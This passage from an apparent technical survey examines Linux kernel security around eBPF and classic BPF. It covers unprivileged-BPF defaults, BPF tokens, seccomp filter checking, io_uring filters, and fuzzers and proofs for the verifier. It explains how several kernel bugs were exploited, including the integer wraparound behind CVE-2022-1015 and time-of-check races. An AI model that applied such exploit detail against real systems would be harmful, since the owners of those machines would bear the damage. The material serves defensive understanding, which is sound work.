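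Gupta (2021), in *Unprivileged BPF default*, tried that, and other developers disagreed about it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, was in favour because the problem was in the hardware and not all hardware had it. Mark Rutland of Arm wanted the same default everywhere. He argued that "Spectre" is a loose name for a group of problems that overlap differently on different processors, so developers would have to keep updating the list of affected processors as they discovered more. Borkmann still agreed with Kroah-Hartman in principle, but settled for a single default because the kernel had no general way to tell which processors had which problem. Gupta (2021), in *bpf: Disallow unprivileged bpf by default*, then turned eBPF off by default for ordinary users on all processors.

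The best argument for a single default seems to be that when the verifier miscalculates a bound, the error usually affects every kind of processor. Nobody in this exchange made that argument. If the run of verifier bugs was a reason to keep ordinary users out, it applied equally to hardware that was immune to Spectre. CVE-2021-3490, though out of place among Gupta's references, would have been good evidence for this.

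Ubuntu has cited both bugs and Spectre as reasons to keep ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. Its newer releases already did so by default because of a history of bugs that let users gain root through eBPF. In March 2022 researchers published new Spectre attacks that manipulate the processor's record of recent branches, and Ubuntu (2022) extended the default to releases 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04. At the time, loading an eBPF program was the only known way to carry out these attacks. (Wiebing and Giuffrida (2025) have since shown that a classic BPF filter can be enough for attacks of this sort.) In the bug report behind the change, *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*, Cascardo justified it by the many security issues that people had found over the years, without citing Spectre.

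| | Spectre | Other security bugs | Few users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, for the main kernel, 2021 | Yes | | |
| Ubuntu, for its newer releases | | Yes | |
| Ubuntu, for its older releases, 2022 | Yes | Yes | |
| Starovoitov, looking back in 2023 | Yes | | Yes |

In the talk that Edge reported, Starovoitov said that only two of the 32 program types were ever open to ordinary users. He estimated that fewer than five people used them, and new variants of Spectre kept appearing, so he thought supporting them was no longer worth the trouble. His account leaves out the verifier's own bugs, although Paul had used one to become root in 2020. For six years, any program running on a typical Linux machine could give the verifier code of its choice, even though hardly anyone needed this.

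### What an attacker needs now

Paul started his Pwn2Own attack on the verifier from a standard user account. On a current system with default settings, an attacker would first have to take over a process that holds CAP_BPF or CAP_SYS_ADMIN to exploit a similar bug.

Distributors consider who can load eBPF programs when they rate new bugs. In CVE-2026-53081, the verifier matched one linked register with two unrelated ones and so skipped a path it should have checked. Red Hat rates the bug Moderate because only root can use eBPF on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Its score on CVSS, the usual scale for vulnerability severity, is 6.4 out of 10, which assumes that the attacker already has high privileges. OSV assumed low privileges for CVE-2026-72111, in which old bounds survived a load, and gave it 8.8.

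The difference in privileges explains only part of this gap. Changing only that entry in Red Hat's assessment from high to low raises the CVSS score from 6.4 to 7.0, which is just enough to move the bug from "Medium" to "High" but well short of 8.8.

Red Hat's assumption also seems better for both bugs, because each depends on a feature that ordinary users cannot use even when unprivileged_bpf_disabled is 0. The setting matters for bugs in the code that checks every program, such as the arithmetic errors of 2017, 2020 and 2021.

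Starovoitov would go further than Red Hat. In his 2023 talk he complained that every verifier bug gets a CVE. He compared CAP_BPF to the capability for loading kernel modules, whose holder can crash the machine. On this view, a verifier bug that lets an unsafe program through is an ordinary bug, because whoever loaded the program was already trusted.

A reader raised a good objection in a comment under Edge's report. Many machines run in lockdown mode, which stops even root from changing the running kernel and blocks modules that lack a valid signature. Lockdown should block unsigned eBPF programs too, unless the verifier is a security boundary, in which case a bug in it is a security hole. Starovoitov's own patches from 2020 are also hard to reconcile with his later position. In them, he presented CAP_BPF with CAP_NET_ADMIN as a combination that prevents access to arbitrary kernel memory,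 which is true only if the verifier is sound.

Ubuntu 19.04 and 19.10 disabled the bpf() call entirely on machines in lockdown, a mode they enforced automatically under Secure Boot. According to Launchpad's *Disabling bpf() syscall on kernel lockdown break apps*, this broke Cilium, which uses eBPF to connect and protect containers, and affected the security tools Suricata and Sysdig.

### Monitoring agents and containers

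The new default helps least with tools like these, because they need the privileges it reserves. A monitoring agent that traces the kernel needs CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. An attacker who takes over the agent can read kernel memory without any verifier bug, since tracing requires reading it. Running the agent in a container doesn't help much. As Starovoitov explained in his talk, a program that can read kernel memory can read all of it, including what belongs to other containers. A verifier bug would let the attacker write to that memory too.

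How much a verifier bug helps an attacker depends on the privileges they already have. Someone who controls an agent running as full root on an ordinary machine gains little, because they can load a kernel module instead. But if an administrator has given a networking agent only CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN, the verifier is most of what separates that agent from the rest of the machine. Dividing these privileges more finely therefore makes Linux rely more on the verifier to enforce the divisions.

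BPF tokens divide them further. Containers often use user namespaces, which let a process be root inside the container without being root on the host. The kernel ignores CAP_BPF when a process holds it only in such a namespace, because, as eBPF Docs puts it, eBPF can see too much of the kernel for that to be safe. An administrator who wanted to run eBPF in a container therefore had to give it real privileges on the host. With tokens, the process goes like this:

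1. A privileged program on the host, such as a container manager, sets up a special file system for the container. Its options list the bpf() commands, map types, program types and attachment points that the container may use.
2. An application in the container uses this file system to create a token.
3. The application passes the token to the kernel with each bpf() call.
4. The kernel checks the call against the list, and checks whether the application has the necessary capabilities inside the container rather than on the host.

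The token grants nothing by itself, as Nakryiko explained when he submitted the patches in January 2024. Canonical's *Privilege delegation using BPF Token* gives an example for LXD, its container manager, in which a container may load only socket filters and create only ring buffers. Incus' *BPF token delegation* describes similar options for Incus, another container manager. In *BPF Tokens in systemd*, Croce presented work on bringing tokens to ordinary system services, arguing that CAP_BPF is all or nothing.

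This is safer than running a container with full privileges. But the list limits the kinds of program that a container may load, and the verifier still has to check each program. A container that may load only socket filters can still exploit a bug in how the verifier handles arithmetic, because that code is shared by all program types. Nakryiko states in *Merge branch 'bpf-token-and-bpf-fs-based-delegation'* that tokens are for applications the administrator trusts, not for reopening eBPF to everyone. That trust gives little protection if someone takes over the application after it is installed.

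### Machines that are still open

Administrators can still set the value back to 0, and Ubuntu's announcement includes the command. Some machines may also let unprivileged users load eBPF programs even though nobody recently chose to allow it. During the 2021 debate, Russell King, who maintained Linux for Arm processors, pointed out that a new default does not affect anyone who builds a kernel from a saved configuration that already mentions the option. Gupta agreed that those users would have to change the option by hand.

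On such a machine the old threat model applies again. Any local user or compromised program can submit socket filters to the verifier. These users get fewer of the verifier's features than a holder of CAP_BPF, and the kernel applies its run-time limits and Spectre checks to their programs. But they can still reach the verifier's shared code for arithmetic and branches, where Paul found his bug.

Cascardo noted that people who depend on unprivileged eBPF could also give CAP_BPF to the program that needs it. This exposes more of the verifier, but to one program instead of every user. That seems better unless the program is easy to attack.

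### A proposal to lock the door after start-up

None of these measures stops a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN from loading a program. On 31 December 2025, Maciej Żenczykowski, an engineer at Google, proposed a setting that would. In *bpf: 'fix' for undefined future potential exploits of BPF_PROG_LOAD*, he called the verifier and compiler amazing but very complex, and thought it unrealistic to expect them ever to be completely secure. Once an administrator set disable_bpf_prog_load to 1, the kernel would refuse all new eBPF programs, even from root, until the machine restarted. Programs already loaded would keep running.

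He had in mind systems like Android, which check the signature on their software as they start. Such a system could load its own eBPF programs while only signed code was running, then set the lock before it connected to a network or opened the user's files. An attacker who arrived later could not use bpf() to exploit bugs in the verifier. The patch added 23 lines, including documentation. It did not restrict classic BPF, which packet capture and seccomp filters need after start-up.

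Starovoitov rejected the proposal within an hour. He replied that the kernel already had unprivileged_bpf_disabled and that he would not add another setting just because Android was slow to upgrade its kernels. Żenczykowski answered that the existing setting was unsuitable. It also stops less privileged processes from creating maps, which Android needs to do after start-up to save memory, and it does not restrict processes that hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN for other reasons.

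Starovoitov defended the restriction on maps because maps had also had bugs. He found it odd to distrust root while trusting less privileged processes to create maps. He recommended BPF tokens or a Linux security module, which can refuse individual operations.

The two had different threat models. Starovoitov treated root as trusted, so in his view a lock against root protects very little. Żenczykowski was defending a phone on which even root should not be able to run new code in the kernel, and where the less privileged processes are signed system software under strict rules of their own. The lock makes sense in that setting, and it relies much less on the verifier than any of the measures Linux has adopted.

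The alternatives would give a similar result, but more could go wrong with them. Żenczykowski had considered writing the rule into Android's existing access policy, but thought it would be hard to check that the policy was correct. Another option was to attach an eBPF program to the kernel's security hooks and have it refuse all later loads. He had found that this failed on kernels built without a certain tracing feature, and had reported the problem in August 2025. He reminded Starovoitov of that report in his last message, which had no reply a month later.

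## Seccomp filters and other small kernel languages

Żenczykowski's lock would not have restricted classic BPF, and neither does the default that bars ordinary users from eBPF. Any process on a Linux machine can still give the kernel a seccomp filter, written in classic BPF, to run in kernel mode. A few short functions check the filter instead of the verifier. They can be short because classic BPF leaves out almost everything that makes eBPF hard to check.

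A process installs a seccomp filter on itself to give up system calls it doesn't need. For example, a program that decodes images has no reason to open network connections. If an attacker takes it over with a malformed image, the filter still blocks those calls, so the attacker can't use them to exploit kernel bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that filtering only reduces how much of the kernel is exposed and isn't a sandbox. But many sandboxes depend on it. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Android isolates every app with seccomp, and that systemd, Docker and Amazon's Firecracker also use it.

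### One record in, one action out

Before each system call, the kernel fills in a record of 64 bytes and runs the filter on it:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The number of the system call |
| 4–7 | The architecture, a code for the calling convention in use |
| 8–15 | The instruction pointer, which shows where in the program the call came from |
| 16–63 | The six arguments, eight bytes each |

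The filter returns a number that stands for an action. From most to least severe, the kernel can kill the process, kill the thread, send the thread a signal, skip the call and return an error, refer the call to a supervising program, refer it to a tracer (such as a debugger), log the call and allow it, or allow it without logging. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the most severe action returned. A process can't remove a filter, so each new one can only make the policy stricter.

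Here is a filter for a process that has already opened its files and now only needs to read and write:

1. Load the four bytes at position 4, the architecture.
2. If they are not the code for 64-bit x86, jump to line 6.
3. Load the four bytes at position 0, the number of the system call.
4. If it is greater than 1, jump to line 6.
5. Return "allow".
6. Return "kill the process".

On 64-bit x86, read is call 0 and write is call 1, so both reach line 5. If the process requests more memory, which is call 9, the kernel kills it. The kernel also kills the process when it tries to exit, which is call 231. This is a crude way to handle an exit, although the process was ending anyway.

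Line 2 matters because the meaning of a system call number depends on the calling convention. *Linux Socket Filtering aka Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, includes a longer filter that allows call 5, which looks up a file's details in the 64-bit convention. In the 32-bit convention, which most 64-bit x86 kernels also accept, call 5 opens a file. A filter without the architecture check would allow both. The kernel's checks would not catch this mistake, because the filter is safe to run even though it enforces the wrong policy.

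### The checks at load

The kernel copies the filter out of the process's memory and checks the copy:

- **Instructions.** Every instruction must be on a list of permitted ones. The list in Linux kernel's *linux/kernel/seccomp.c* has 41 entries, and the kernel rejects anything else. It leaves out eight instructions that packet filters may use, including every load whose position comes from a register.
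- **Loads.** A load from the record takes four bytes. The position is a constant in the instruction, and it must be a multiple of 4 below 64, so there are only 16 possible loads.
- **Scratch memory.** A filter has 16 cells for temporary values. The cell's number is also a constant, and it must be below 16. The filter must write a cell before reading it.
- **Constants in arithmetic.** The kernel rejects division by a constant zero and shifts by 32 bits or more.
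- **Jumps.** Every jump must go forwards and land inside the program.
- **Length.** A filter may have at most 4,096 instructions, and the last must be a return. All the filters on a process may add up to 32,768 instructions, with a charge of four extra for each earlier filter.

These rules guarantee that the filter ends. Execution only moves forward, so each instruction runs at most once. The filter can't run past the end because its last instruction is a return.

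They also make memory access safe. Every address a seccomp filter uses is a constant in its instructions, so the checker can compare it with a limit without analyzing the program. Registers never serve as addresses, as they can in eBPF, so their values don't affect memory safety. The checker doesn't track those values, so it can't have a bug like Paul's.

The rule about scratch memory is the closest to what the eBPF verifier does, because whether the filter has written a cell can depend on the path it took. The checker keeps 16 bits, one for each cell, and goes through the program once from top to bottom. When it finds a jump, it records at the target which cells the filter has written so far. Where several paths meet, it counts a cell as written only if every path has written it. Jumps only go forwards, so the checker has already passed every jump to an instruction by the time it gets there.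 It never needs to revisit an instruction or follow paths separately, so it needs no state pruning.

This makes the check less precise. Suppose a filter writes a cell on one branch and later reads it only if it took that branch. The filter is safe, but the checker rejects it because it doesn't track which branch was taken once the branches meet. Users don't seem to mind, since a list of permitted system calls rarely needs such code.

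One danger, dividing by a register that holds zero, does depend on the register's value. The kernel adds a test for this when it prepares the filter to run. If the divisor is zero, the filter returns 0, which in seccomp means "kill the thread".

The seccomp record is always the same size, so one comparison when the filter is loaded is enough to check that a read stays within it. According to a comment in Apple's *bsd/net/bpf_filter.c*, packet filters also need checks at run time because packets vary in length.

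A filter that passes all these checks can still do harm. Some programs start with root's privileges and soon give them up with a system call. A malicious filter could skip that call and report success, leaving the program running as root. The kernel therefore accepts a filter only from a process that is privileged in its own namespace or has set a flag called no_new_privs. With the flag set, neither the process nor its children can gain privileges by starting a program that would otherwise run as root.

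### What a filter can't express

A seccomp filter can compare the arguments in its record with constants, though a 64-bit argument takes two loads because the registers hold only 32 bits. But many arguments are pointers. A call to open a file passes the address of the file's path, and the filter can read the address but not the path, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "only files under /tmp".

A filter also keeps no state between system calls, which causes a problem for container managers. Jia and colleagues show this with runc, which Docker and Kubernetes use. To start a container, runc installs the filter, drops its privileges, and then calls exec to replace itself with the container's program. It has to install the filter first because it may need its privileges to do so. The filter must then allow exec, and it can't block exec after the first call. Most containers can therefore start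 new programs for as long as they run, whether they need to or not.

Jia and colleagues built a version of seccomp that accepts eBPF filters and used it for several policies that classic BPF can't express:

| Policy | What a classic filter lacks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how often a process may make a certain call | A counter | CVE-2016-0728, in which repeated calls overflow a reference count |
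| Forbid certain sequences of calls | A record of the previous call | An attack on a buffer overflow in BusyBox |
| Keep two calls from running at the same time | A way to wait | CVE-2018-18281 and other race conditions |
| Apply different rules during start-up and normal service | A record of the current phase | Six servers, including NGINX and Redis |

For the last of these, they report that eBPF reduces the number of system calls available during start-up by 33.6% to 55.4%. The largest reduction is for Memcached, a cache server, which needs 45 calls to start and 83 to serve requests, or 101 distinct calls in all. With classic BPF, the start-up filter must allow all 101, because a later filter can't allow a call that an earlier one blocked. An eBPF filter can switch from the start-up calls to the serving calls, so it allows only 45 during start-up, which is 55.4% fewer.

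The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because attackers usually reach a server after it starts accepting requests, and in that phase both kinds of filter allow the same 83 calls. The counters and the rules about simultaneous calls seem more useful, because they can block attacks on a known kernel bug before a fix is ready.

### Why reading the path would not be enough

Letting filters follow pointers would not by itself make path rules safe. The path is in the process's own memory, and another thread of the same process can change it:

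| Event | Path in memory |
|---|---|
| Thread A asks the kernel to open a file | /tmp/notes |
| The filter reads the path and allows the call | /tmp/notes |
| Thread B overwrites the path | /etc/passwd |
| The kernel reads the path and opens the file | /etc/passwd |

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Classic BPF avoids it because its programs cannot follow pointers. The arguments themselves are safe to check because the kernel has already copied them out of the processor's registers, and other threads can't reach the copies.

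A seccomp filter can refer a system call to a separate supervisor program, which can read the process's memory and apply any policy. The race remains, because the memory can still change after the supervisor reads it. Using a supervisor is also slow. In Jia and colleagues' measurements, a trivial system call took about 332 processor cycles with an eBPF filter and about 15,000 with a supervisor.

The sound remedy is for the kernel to copy the data once, then check and use that same copy. This is hard because some calls pass structures that contain further pointers. According to *seccomp feature development*, a set of slides from 2020, Linus Torvalds refused to handle these nested pointers, saying "we shouldn't make seccomp and friends incredibly more complicated for it". The slides propose copying only one level of data, and only for calls where someone has shown a need. *seccomp and pointers*,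 a later Linux Plumbers Conference proposal, lists the checker among its open questions. Some of these structures grow as the kernel gains features, so the filter's record would no longer have one fixed size.

Kerrisk (2025), in *Seccomp*, points to Landlock, a security module that Linux added in 2021, as a possible way to enforce path rules outside seccomp filters. Landlock checks access deeper in the kernel, after the kernel has worked out which file the path refers to, so a later change to the path text makes no difference.

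### The argument over eBPF filters

In *eBPF seccomp() filters*, Corbet (2021) described eBPF for seccomp as an often-requested change that security concerns had blocked. Sargun Dhillon had proposed it in February 2018, without support for maps. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, asked what it was for, and preferred to keep classic BPF until there was "an overwhelmingly good reason" to change. His question was fair because, without maps, an eBPF filter still couldn't keep state between system calls.

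Zhu (2021) tried again in *eBPF seccomp filters*, a set of twelve patches with a list of uses, including filters that allow exec only once. One of the patches, *bpf, seccomp* (Dhillon, 2021), let a privileged user load a filter and pass it to an unprivileged user to attach. The patches also let filters read a process's memory, but Zhu acknowledged that this did not solve the race and told users not to base a policy on these reads.

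Lutomirski (2021), replying in the same thread, separated three things that the patches had combined:

| Change | Lutomirski's view |
|---|---|
| Writing filters in the eBPF language | Generally in favour |
| Letting filters keep state | Not at all sure |
| Letting filters read the process's memory | Even less convinced |

He valued the existing design because it was simple enough for people to understand the whole implementation and because it worked for processes with no privileges, whereas eBPF had no settled rules for who could use its maps. He also mentioned an easier way to get the exec-once filter, which would not require changing the language. If the kernel let certain filters be replaced, a container manager could swap in a stricter one after the call.

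Cook's objection was to eBPF's record. He searched the kernel's history for fixes to the main eBPF code whose descriptions mentioned overflows, leaks, privilege escalation, exposure or use-after-free:

| Year | Fixes |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 |
| 2016 | 4 |
| 2017 | 13 |
| 2018 | 16 |
| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 12 |
| 2021, to 1 June | 6 |

Cook concluded that the rate was "way too high for a sandboxing primitive to depend on". His count is crude because it includes bugs that only root could reach and misses any soundness bug whose fix used none of those words. It also covers only one directory, which leaves out the JIT compilers for each processor. A matching count for seccomp would have made the comparison stronger, but he gave none. Even so, the change of default seven months later suggests his conclusion was broadly right.

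Jia, Zhu and colleagues answered both objections in their 2023 paper. They supplied the missing uses, and they dealt with the race by copying the memory into the kernel or write-protecting it while the call runs. They argue that their system is as safe as seccomp and eBPF. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Cook, who thought eBPF wasn't safe enough. Jia and colleagues expected the bugs to be a temporary problem that formally verified checkers and compilers would eventually solve. The soundness bugs of 2026 show that Linux hasn't solved it yet.

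Their fallback, which lets an administrator restrict eBPF filters to processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, is more convincing. Most container managers already have that capability. Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) lists a talk that presented this root-only version as the safe case. An attacker inside the container could not load a filter, but could still try to exploit mistakes in the one the manager had installed. However, the restriction would also stop an unprivileged browser or image decoder from using the new filters to confine itself, which is the use Lutomirski valued most.

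### The same choice in 2026

Kernel developers faced a similar decision over io_uring, a newer interface for input and output. A program puts its requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, so it doesn't need a system call for each one. Seccomp filters run on system calls, so they can't inspect the queued requests. Axboe (2026), in *io_uring cBPF filter support*, explained that container managers who cared about filtering could only block io_uring completely.

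In a January 2026 patch, Axboe gave io_uring its own filters, which use classic BPF. His stated reason was that containers often can't use eBPF, while any user can load classic BPF. The checker allows the same 41 instructions as seccomp's and applies the same rule for loads, but to a different record. The filter returns 1 to permit a request or 0 to deny it.

The new filters can also check some data behind pointers. The kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before it runs the filters, then uses the same copy to carry out the request. A filter can therefore inspect the options in a structure that the program passed by address, and another thread can't change them afterwards. The filter language needed no new features for this, because the kernel follows the pointer and puts the result in the record. Torvalds merged the patches on 10 February, according to the Linux kernel's *History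 log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c*.

### What seccomp still shares with eBPF

Once a filter has passed its checks, the kernel translates it into eBPF bytecode and, on most processors, compiles it with the same JIT compiler it uses for eBPF programs. Jia and colleagues cite a speed-up of up to four times on 64-bit x86. The filter still can't use eBPF maps or helpers, because the kernel has already rejected any program that isn't valid classic BPF.

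A seccomp filter's trusted computing base therefore includes the translator, the JIT compiler and the processor, but not the verifier, the helpers or the maps. A compiler bug could turn a harmless filter into dangerous machine code. The small language also gives some protection against such bugs. CVE-2021-29154, for instance, depended on a backward jump, which a classic filter can't contain. The language gives much less protection against processor flaws, as the speculative attacks through classic BPF showed.

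### Does a small language suffice?

Seccomp's record suggests that a small language is much easier to check than a large one. Linux and other systems have had many small kernel languages. Gbadamosi and colleagues note that Linux's networking code had several special-purpose virtual machines before eBPF. But attackers have got past the checks on some kernel languages that are smaller than classic BPF.

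**Socket diagnosis.** Linux lets a user program request a list of open network connections and attach a short filter, for example to select certain ports. The filter language has at most about a dozen instructions, and the kernel audits each filter before running it. In CVE-2010-3880, the audit itself worked correctly but could be applied to the wrong bytes. A request can carry several labelled items, and the kernel audited the item labelled as bytecode but ran whichever item came first. Elhage (2010) explains in *inet_diag* that a request with a different item in front would therefore make the kernel check one string of bytes and run another. A user could put a loop in the unchecked bytes and hang the kernel.

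The fix made both steps look up the item the same way. The mistake was outside the checker and the language, so a better checker or a smaller language would not have prevented it. Seccomp avoids this mistake by checking and translating a single copy of the filter.

nftables, Linux's current firewall, builds its rules from small operations that pass data through registers, which occupy 80 bytes on the kernel's stack. When a user adds a rule, the kernel checks that each operation stays within those 80 bytes. The register number and the length are both constants in the rule, just as positions are in a seccomp filter, so the check doesn't require range tracking.

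CVE-2022-1015, which David Bouman found, was an error in that one comparison. Registers are four bytes long, so the kernel multiplied the register number by 4, added the length, and tested whether the total was at most 80. It did this in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2³² wraps round to 0. Take the register number 2³⁰ − 4 and a length of 16:

4 × (2³⁰ − 4) + 16 = 2³²

The total wrapped to 0 and passed the check. The kernel then stored only the lowest byte of the register number, which is 252, so the operation used memory starting 1,008 bytes from the start of an 80-byte area. An attacker could read and write other parts of the kernel's stack and go on to become root. Changing firewall rules requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, but many distributions let ordinary users get it inside their own user namespace, which was enough for the attack.

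The classic BPF checker faces the same danger in unconditional jumps, whose distance is also a 32-bit number that the user supplies. It subtracts the current position from the program's length, a calculation that can't wrap round, and compares the distance with the result. Adding the distance to the current position would look almost as simple, but the check would be wrong for inputs that make the sum wrap round.

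**DTrace.** Sun Microsystems designed DTrace to let administrators trace a running Solaris system, and Apple later adopted it for macOS. Scripts compile to a bytecode that allows only forward jumps, so they always end. They read kernel memory at addresses that can't be known in advance, so DTrace does much of its memory checking at run time. If a script tries to read an invalid address, the kernel catches the fault and reports an error.

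This protects the system from bad addresses in a script, but not from errors in the code that carries out the script's requests. Kevin Backhouse found one such error in macOS, CVE-2017-13782, in which that code did not properly check an index into the traced function's arguments. A script could use a bad index to read kernel memory beyond those arguments. eBPF's helpers have had similar errors.

**Fonts in Windows.** In some font formats, each character is a small program that draws its outline. For many years Windows ran these programs in kernel mode, even though anyone could supply one by embedding a font in a document or web page.

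The programs keep their numbers on a stack. In 2015 Mateusz Jurczyk of Google reported that one instruction, BLEND, could move the stack pointer outside the stack because the interpreter did not check the pointer's new position (CVE-2015-0093). Later instructions in the same font would then read and write other kernel memory. The interpreter still accepted BLEND even though the kind of adjustable font it was made for had largely fallen out of use. Seccomp, by contrast, rejects classic BPF instructions that its filters don't need.

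The font interpreter had to check every instruction as it ran, so one missing check was enough for a malicious font to compromise the kernel. Windows 10 moved the interpreter out of the kernel into a user-mode process with few privileges. An attacker can still use a malicious font to take over that process, but then needs a second bug to reach the kernel.

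## Testing and proving the verifier, and alternatives to it

Windows could move its font interpreter out of the kernel because drawing letters doesn't require kernel mode. Most eBPF programs are only useful inside the kernel, so developers and researchers have tried to make the verifier more trustworthy, first by testing it and then by proving parts of it correct. Others propose replacing the verifier or limiting the damage when it is wrong.

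### How a fuzzer can recognise an unsafe program

A fuzzer can generate thousands of programs a minute, but it also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding when the software under test has made a mistake. For most software, the rule can be that a crash counts as a mistake. But a verifier that wrongly accepts a program doesn't crash, and the program may never receive the input that makes it misbehave. In a 2024 talk, Tardy and Chaignon described these usually silent failures as the main obstacle for fuzzers, which are good at finding crashes and deadlocks.

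Google's fuzzer Buzzer, which found the missing precision marks of CVE-2023-2163, looks for particular kinds of misbehaviour. One strategy generates programs that try to write outside a map, then checks whether any program the verifier accepted did so. This is fast, but Buzzer's developers have to guess in advance how a program will go wrong. By the time of the talk, Buzzer had found two vulnerabilities.

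*Finding correctness bugs in eBPF verifier* (EuroSys 2024) presents BVF, a tool that generates programs likely to pass the verifier and adds run-time checks to them, so that an invalid operation produces an error report instead of quietly damaging memory. A program the verifier accepts should never trigger such a report. BVF found 11 previously unknown vulnerabilities in eBPF, six of them in the verifier's logic.

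Both tools still need the program to do something wrong while they are watching. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a way to catch the verifier's mistaken belief itself. In simplified form it works like this:

1. Run a program that the verifier has accepted and record the values in its registers. Suppose that r1 holds 5 at a certain line.
2. At that line, add a test for whether r1 is 5, and put a forbidden instruction on the branch where it is.
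3. Give the new program to the verifier.

A sound verifier has to reject the new program, because the run has shown that r1 can be 5. If the verifier accepts it, its summary of r1 must have left out a value that r1 can hold. The fuzzer doesn't need to turn this error into an out-of-bounds access, which is the hard part for Buzzer. Sun and Su reported 15 bugs, two of which let a local user gain higher privileges.

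Chaignon has since proposed building a related check into the kernel for use in testing. When the check is on, the kernel saves what the verifier expects of each register and stack slot at the points where it may skip a path. As the program runs, the kernel compares the real values with these expectations and warns if one doesn't fit. According to the 2025 proposal, the check covers only numbers for now, so it would miss cases where the verifier mistakes a pointer's type.

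### Comparing the verifier with a specification

These oracles reveal little about programs that the verifier rejects, since those programs never run. They also tend to miss errors that leak information without corrupting memory. *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) instead defines what "safe" means for each instruction.

The SpecCheck specification gives each instruction a set of conditions that must hold before it runs and a description of what it changes. For instance, a program can flip the bits of a register's lower half only if it has initialised the register, the register isn't r10 (which programs can't modify), and the register holds a number or the user has the right to leak pointers. SpecCheck translates a whole program into a chain of such conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, a tool that takes a logical formula about numbers or bits and either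 finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. The solver works with exact values rather than ranges, so its answer should be more precise than the verifier's. If the two disagree about a program, one of them is wrong.

This precision makes the fuzzer, Veritas, slow. A check takes 10 seconds on average, and with 224 processor cores Veritas tests about 25 programs a second, compared with 700 for Buzzer. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep the programs short. They examined the kernel's own tests and programs that trigger known verifier bugs, and found that most had no more than 30 instructions.

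Veritas found 15 bugs over three months of intermittent running. In three of them the verifier accepted unsafe programs, and in nine it rejected safe ones. In another, the verifier allowed a misuse of atomic instructions. The last two were ordinary coding errors in the verifier itself.

One of the unsafe cases involved a kernel function that programs use to loop over a range of numbers. The function keeps its position in a small structure on the program's stack. The verifier didn't check that the program passed this structure, so a program could pass a pointer to a map value instead. A user-space program could then change the map while the loop ran and keep the kernel looping forever. This causes no memory error, so a fuzzer that checks only for memory errors would miss the bug.

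Another bug began with an optimisation. If a program writes one byte to an eight-byte stack slot, the other seven may still contain part of an old pointer, but the verifier treated all eight as an ordinary number. It was meant to do this only for users who are allowed to see kernel addresses, but it mistakenly did so for everyone.

| Oracle | Evidence of a bug | Bugs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzer | An accepted program does something the fuzzer was watching for | 2 vulnerabilities by 2024 |
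| BVF | An accepted program causes a run-time error | 11, of which 6 in the verifier's reasoning |
| State embedding | The verifier rules out a value that a register really held | 15, of which 12 unsafe acceptances |
| SpecCheck | The verifier and the specification disagree | 15, of which 3 unsafe acceptances |

The counts are weak evidence of which oracle is best, because the researchers tested different kernels for different lengths of time, and each team could only find bugs that earlier ones had left. (Lyu and colleagues, who give the breakdown for state embedding, could trace only 11 of those 15 bugs in the kernel's mailing lists.) A more useful comparison gives the oracles programs already known to trigger bugs, so that the result doesn't depend on the luck of generating them. Lyu and colleagues gave SpecCheck the programs behind 14 verifier bugs that four earlier fuzzers had found,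 and it caught all 14. They then gave their own bug-triggering programs to Buzzer and another fuzzer, BRF, and neither flagged any of them. BVF and the state-embedding tool weren't publicly available, so the researchers could only reason about how those two would have done, and concluded that the tools might have caught one bug.

SpecCheck covers all 171 current instruction codes but only the 50 most used of 455 kernel functions, and the fuzzer reached only 32% of the branches in the code it measured. The specification took an engineer about nine weeks, which is little work for a first version, but somebody has to extend it whenever eBPF gains a feature.

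### The NCC audit

People can also find bugs by reading the code. In 2024 the eBPF Foundation, an industry body that funds work on eBPF, commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review the verifier's source. The audit's most serious finding was the bug in linked registers that Theis reported, which a program could use to read and write kernel memory.

This was the error that returned after Borkmann had fixed it. The auditors had done their job, but an audit covers only the code as it stood at the time, and nothing stopped the same mistake from coming back. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, describes a newer audit of eBPF that has also produced confirmed findings. Alongside the audit, it is paying to extend the kernel's memory-error detector to compiled eBPF programs. This may be the better investment, because the detector can also be used on later versions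 of the code.

### What Agni proves

Testing and auditing can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Agni, a tool from researchers at Rutgers University, can show this for part of the verifier. It checks the soundness condition introduced earlier, that an abstract operator must never leave out a result the machine could produce.

A compiler turns the kernel's own C functions into LLVM IR, a simpler language that many compilers use internally, and Agni translates this into a logical formula about 64-bit words. Agni then uses an SMT solver to search for a counterexample, which is an abstract value and a number it stands for where the real result falls outside the verifier's new summary. Any counterexample is a soundness bug, and if the solver shows that none exists, the operator is sound for every input. Testing could not establish this, because there are 3⁶⁴ tnums of 64 bits, so an operator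 that takes two of them has about 10⁶¹ combinations of input.

For a conditional jump, suppose the program compares two registers under a condition *C*, and the verifier's summaries of them are *R*₁ and *R*₂. On the path where the condition holds, the verifier narrows these to *R*₁′ and *R*₂′. Vishwanathan and colleagues give Agni's requirement, which must hold for every *x*₁ in γ(*R*₁) and *x*₂ in γ(*R*₂):

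if *C*(*x*₁, *x*₂) is true, then *x*₁ ∈ γ(*R*₁′) and *x*₂ ∈ γ(*R*₂′)

A matching requirement applies to the path where the condition is false. The function that Paul exploited in 2020 fails this test, so a solver could have found the bug.

The proof still relies on the solver and the translation into logic being correct, and on the requirement being the right one. But Agni works from the C code, so researchers can rerun it on each new kernel, which is a big advantage over a handwritten proof for a single version.

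### Proofs about tristate numbers

Some operators are too hard for a solver to check at full width. In their 2021 paper, Vishwanathan and colleagues used a solver to check the kernel's tnum operators. It could check addition, subtraction and the bitwise operations at the full 64 bits, but it couldn't get beyond 8 bits for multiplication.

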